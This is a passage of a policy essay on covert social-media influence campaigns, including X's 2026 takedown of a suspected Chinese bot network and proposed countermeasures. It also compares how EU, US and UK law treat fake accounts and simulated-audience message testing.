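In late August 2026, X announced that its safety team had found a suspected Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. Two hundred of the accounts had posted about American AI and energy policy, for example blaming data centres for high electricity bills. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, DiResta (2026) describes this as X's first public takedown in years. X said that it suspends accounts that break its authenticity rules, but it did not say when it had removed these accounts.

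X did not explain how it found the network. OpenAI's investigation of similar comments may have helped, because at least two of X's example images had appeared in OpenAI's June report, according to TechSpot's *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears* (2026). Graphika's work may also have helped, because it had linked 119 fake accounts on ten platforms to Spamouflage, a Chinese state-affiliated operation, according to News Radio 1200 WOAI's *China-Linked Bot Farm Spread Anti-Data Center Content, X And OpenAI Find* (2026).

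X published screenshots but did not name the accounts or their operator. Darren Linvill of Clemson University could still check part of the story by searching Clemson's stored data from suspended X accounts for an obscure hashtag visible in the screenshots. Stan (2026) reports in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* that Linvill found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it.

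The data-centre campaign was evidently tiny, though Linvill's conclusion that "no real humans saw these posts" goes slightly beyond his data, since people can read a post without liking it. X also seems to have caught these accounts quickly and announced it months later. Less is known about the rest of the network. Fifty-nine accounts are about 30% of the 200 and 0.03% of the 200,000. X did not say what the other 199,800 accounts had posted, and outsiders can't find out without a list of them.

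Before 2022, Twitter often gave researchers data on influence operations. The Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations between 2019 and 2024. On 26 October 2022, Twitter released posts from six networks, three linked to China and three to Iran, that had targeted the US midterm elections. Six days later, Stanford and the Atlantic Council's DFRLab published an independent analysis. The networks had produced 705,864 tweets, 84% of which got no likes. The researchers also looked for related accounts on other platforms and found some Iranian activity on Reddit, which Twitter could not have seen in its own records.

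Even then, outsiders couldn't check everything. Twitter might conclude from login records that a network operated from China, but those records didn't always show who ran it or whether the government was involved. Researchers found evidence to support Twitter's explanation in some cases but not others.

X's announcement had 3.2 million views by 1 September, which means many more people heard about the data-centre posts than reacted to them. Sarah Rogers, the US under secretary of state for public diplomacy, praised the announcement as a shift towards exposing propaganda. News Radio 1200 WOAI reports that the findings from X and OpenAI intensified a political dispute before the midterms. Vague disclosure does real harm here, because many Americans already objected to data centres and a headline about 200,000 Chinese bots makes their objections easier to dismiss.

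In October, X said it had suspended another 13,000 accounts allegedly linked to Iran, China and Russia. It credited "proactive sweeps and investigations". Sunil (2026), in *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations*, notes that X didn't say how many accounts were linked to each country.

Researchers can do some work without a platform's help. For the *PNAS* study of Storm-1516, Linvill, his colleague Patrick Warren and their co-authors mostly counted posts on X instead of collecting them. They tracked 11 invented stories about Ukraine's President Zelenskyy, including one about his wife buying Cartier jewellery. Linvill says in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) that about 8% of posts about Zelenskyy in the week after a story appeared were about that story. The method works because almost nobody had mentioned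 Zelenskyy and Cartier together before. It could not isolate a campaign that repeats a common complaint, such as high electricity bills.

### Why a platform might tolerate fake accounts

Schroeder and colleagues, writing in *Science*, doubt that voluntary action will be enough. Fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue, and users can't leave a platform in protest over fake accounts they believe are real. But people may leave if they come to think that much of what they read is artificial, which would hurt a business that depends on their attention. They predict that platforms would then reduce fake activity to a tolerable level without trying to eliminate it.

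A rough calculation shows when the threat of users disengaging would lead a platform to remove fake accounts. Suppose these accounts generate 4% of the platform's engagement and advertisers can't tell this from real engagement. The platform profits from removing them only if they would otherwise drive away more than about 4% of real engagement. Obvious spam might do that, but a convincing swarm would drive away hardly anyone, so the threat gives platforms the least reason to remove the accounts that are hardest to recognise.

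Recent cases give mixed support to the incentive argument. X removed the networks on its platform without any known legal order. But the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes millions of scam adverts with billions of impressions on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission provisionally concluded that Meta had failed to put in place or adapt measures to detect the fake accounts behind many of them. This fits the incentive argument because Meta earns money from adverts, although the Commission didn't address the company's motives.

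### Five proposals from *Science*

Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to run coordination detectors continuously on live traffic and submit the detectors to public audits. They would examine behaviour, so nobody would have to rule on whether a post is true. A platform that refused could lose its place in app stores or advertising markets.

Coordination detectors have caught some past operations and missed others, and running them constantly would produce more mistakes. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of real accounts each day, and each day's errors were independent, it would flag about 31% of real accounts at least once a year. In practice, many errors would fall on the same very active people, so fewer users would be wrongly flagged, but those users would be flagged repeatedly. Schroeder and colleagues would require companies to disclose flags promptly and let people contest them.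 They also warn that a government could use a badly designed mandate to punish platforms selectively. A ministry that could have an app delisted after a failed audit could put strong pressure on any platform popular with its critics.

Users could also get optional "AI shields", which would label posts that probably come from a swarm, explain why, and let people hide them or rank them lower. Scoring posts on the user's own device would protect privacy, and users' anonymised feedback could provide early warning of new campaigns. The article cites no trial of such a tool. The experiment by Gallegos and colleagues gives little reason to expect much from labels alone, but hiding a post prevents exposure to it.

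The shields also have a technical problem, because one person's phone holds only the posts in that person's feed, which is too little to reveal coordination. The phone would need scores or lists from elsewhere, and whoever supplied them would influence what people see. Schroeder and colleagues themselves object that swarms could corrupt the shared feedback by approving their own propaganda and reporting legitimate opponents.

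An "AI Influence Observatory" would address the problem that Linvill faced with X. It would be a network of universities, non-governmental organisations and international bodies with common standards of evidence and secure access to data. An impartial body could investigate serious cross-border cases and publish verified reports, which national regulators could use to justify penalties.

Stanford's work is the best evidence that such an observatory could succeed, though the reaction to it also shows how one could fail. DiResta helped run the Election Integrity Partnership, which the Stanford observatory started. Critics accused the partnership of censoring Americans on the government's behalf during the 2020 election. She says the State Department's Global Engagement Center sent it 15 relevant tips without asking for anyone's removal, and that the researchers considered nine worth passing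 to a platform. DiResta is defending her own project, though she links to the full documents. An observatory whose reports could lead to sanctions would attract even more political pressure, and it would still depend on platforms for data.

The *Science* article also proposes making manipulation less profitable. Platforms would pay nothing for content that malicious swarms spread, ignore fake engagement when ranking posts and sharing revenue, and publish audited figures on bot traffic. Advertisers could then see how much of their money goes on bots, which could change the calculation in the previous section. These measures should work best against commercial operators, such as the YouTube channels that earned views from war coverage. A foreign ministry needs reach rather than advertising income, so ignoring fake likes in the ranking would hurt it more than withholding payment. But anyone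 could then buy fake likes for a rival in the hope that the platform would penalise the rival's posts.

Their riskiest proposal is to use defensive AI agents to answer a campaign with openly labelled counter-messages. The corrections in Costello and colleagues' experiments suggest this could work on people who agree to talk, but a defensive agent would have trouble getting people's attention, as any other persuader would. It could also publicise a campaign that nobody had noticed, such as the 90 posts about data centres.

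Schroeder and colleagues call this perhaps the most perilous of their countermeasures, because a government could use such agents to suppress dissent or promote itself. They would allow the agents only after someone has verified a campaign, and only with independent oversight, public criteria for what counts as manipulation, and clear watermarks. Few governments could meet these conditions, and those most likely to abuse the agents would probably ignore them. The proposals for better data and audited figures carry much less risk.

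### The EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) places its heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year, these platforms must assess the risks their services pose to elections and public debate, including from fake accounts and automated manipulation, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Independent auditors, whom the platforms pay, check their compliance annually. Platforms must also maintain a public advert library and give researchers access to publicly available data. National regulators can vet researchers for access to internal data, under detailed rules that took effect in October 2025.

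The European Commission enforces these duties and can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

| Date | Company | Action | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | X | Fine of €120 million | Paid blue ticks, advert library and researchers' access to data |
| July 2026 | X | Commission accepts X's plan to comply | Transparency and researchers' access to data |
| November 2026 | TikTok | Preliminary finding of a breach | Design of the video feed |
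| December 2026 | Meta | Preliminary finding of a breach | Scam adverts |

The fine on X was the first under the DSA. Pingen (2026) explains in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* that the Commission found that X's paid ticks deceived users and exposed them to impersonation fraud, and that its advert library was hard to use for research. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* adds that researchers could no longer access data independently and that X's procedure for granting access was full of obstacles.

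X got six months to carry out the plan the Commission accepted in July, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE* (2026). It was therefore still within that period when it announced the Chinese network. Full compliance might not have helped Linvill much, because the rule X broke covers public data and a suspended account is no longer public. Researchers who want the deleted posts may have to use the slower procedure for internal data, and they must show that their work concerns risks in the EU.

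None of the actions in the table concerns a covert political campaign. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports that the TikTok case is about a "rabbit hole" effect in the app's recommendations. Sarah K's overview for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026), also focuses on children's safety and addictive design. The Commission did open an investigation into TikTok's handling of election risks in December 2024, after Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential vote.

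The Meta case could matter most for influence operations because the Commission treats detecting automated fake accounts as part of the duty to reduce risk, and the same reasoning could apply to accounts that push political stories. The Commission's findings are still preliminary, and Meta can contest them. They also raise doubts about the audits. According to the Commission, the scam risk stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments, even though auditors were supposed to check the company's compliance every year.

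A separate EU regulation on political advertising has applied since October 2025. It requires political adverts to name their sponsor and restricts the use of personal data to target them. It also bans adverts from non-EU sponsors in the three months before a vote. Meta and Google responded by ending political advertising in the EU, which removed a channel for honest campaigns without hindering operators who post through fake accounts.

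### What American law allows

The First Amendment limits American governments, not companies, so X may remove a fake account under its own rules. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a platform's choices about which posts to show are protected expression. A law ordering platforms to delete false political posts would be very hard to defend, because the Court decided in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that a statement doesn't lose protection just because it is false. The Court has also protected anonymous political leaflets, so Congress couldn't simply require everyone to post under a real name.

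Even a duty to publish reports can be unconstitutional. California required large platforms to report how they defined and handled several kinds of content, including disinformation and foreign political interference. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that those provisions probably violated the First Amendment. A law that required only the number of fake accounts removed might survive, since companies wouldn't have to take positions on contested categories of speech. The full public audits that Schroeder and colleagues propose would face a serious constitutional challenge.

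American law is stricter about money and sponsorship. Foreign nationals may not spend money to influence American elections, and people who do political work in the United States for a foreign government generally have to register. These rules help when prosecutors can identify someone within reach. They were of little use against 59 accounts because X did not name the operator.

Officials may warn a platform about an account as long as they don't coerce the platform. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to such contacts because the plaintiffs had no standing to sue. The ruling therefore left much of the boundary between advice and coercion unsettled.

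Since then, the federal government has closed or shrunk most of the offices that could give such warnings. The FBI disbanded its Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025, and the government's cybersecurity agency stopped its work on election disinformation. In April 2025, the State Department closed the office that had replaced the Global Engagement Center. In August, the director of national intelligence announced deep cuts to the Foreign Malign Influence Center. Supporters of these decisions argue that the offices encouraged censorship.

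Nobody has measured how many campaigns go unnoticed as a result. The country can still trace some campaigns, since Graphika and other independent researchers linked the Talarico video to Storm-1516. But private researchers lack access to intercepted communications and human sources, and they can't compel a platform to hand over records. The public now depends more on what companies choose to publish.

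### The British offence of foreign interference

The UK combines a criminal offence with duties on platforms. Under the National Security Act 2023, a person can commit foreign interference by misrepresenting who they are in order to influence British politics on behalf of a foreign power. The Online Safety Act 2023 makes foreign interference a priority offence, so platforms must assess the risk of such content, take proportionate steps against it and remove it quickly once they know about it. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine them up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

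The law sensibly targets deception rather than false opinions. But a moderator who sees a misleading post about a by-election usually can't tell whether a foreign state is behind it. The offence also doesn't cover a domestic party or company that runs fake accounts entirely for its own benefit. The EU's risk duties are less precise, but they apply to manipulation from any source.

### Whether any rule reaches the simulated audience

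The main EU, American and British laws regulate what happens before and after the simulation much more than the simulation itself.

| Step | Rules that may apply | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Profiling people | EU data protection law | Invented people and broad demographic descriptions |
| Testing drafts on a simulated audience | Some laws against preparing a crime | Most testing, including all ordinary commercial testing |
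| Buying adverts | Sponsorship and targeting rules | Unpaid posts |
| Publishing through fake accounts | DSA risk duties and the British offence | Anything the operator did before publication |

EU data protection law treats political opinions as sensitive data. An operator who scrapes Europeans' posts to infer how each person votes would usually need their explicit consent or another specific legal ground. But a campaign can simulate an audience without using anyone's personal data, for example by having a model play "a 50-year-old farmer in eastern Poland". Models are also poor at predicting how particular people will react, so a ban on personal profiles would remove little of what a campaign gains from ranking its drafts. Such a ban would do more to protect dissidents from the kind of files that the MEK-linked network kept.

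The EU AI Act classifies AI systems intended to influence votes as high-risk. This classification brings documentation and human oversight duties, which the EU has postponed until December 2027. It excludes systems whose output people don't see directly, such as tools that optimise a campaign's organisation or logistics. Voters never see a simulated audience's scores, so a developer could argue that a tool that only ranks messages is exempt. The argument would be weaker if the same system also wrote and sent the winning message.

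The Act also bans AI systems that use deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. This ban could apply to an automated campaign as a whole. But testing messages on simulated people harms nobody by itself, so a regulator would have to connect the tests to messages that reached real people.

Criminal law can apply before a campaign publishes anything. Australia, for instance, makes it an offence to prepare for or plan foreign interference. Ranking drafts on a simulated audience might count as preparation if prosecutors could show that someone did it for a covert operation on behalf of a foreign government. They would need the operator's files or a supplier's records to prove it. A health agency could legally rank drafts the same way, because the offence depends on the purpose and the foreign principal.

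A general ban on simulated audiences would be a mistake. It would stop a pharmacy from testing its vaccination reminders this way, but an operator abroad could keep using an open-weight model. Instead, without monitoring everyone's drafts, authorities that already have good evidence of a covert campaign could demand its test results, account records and payment records. The test results would help show what the operator intended and which groups the messages targeted.
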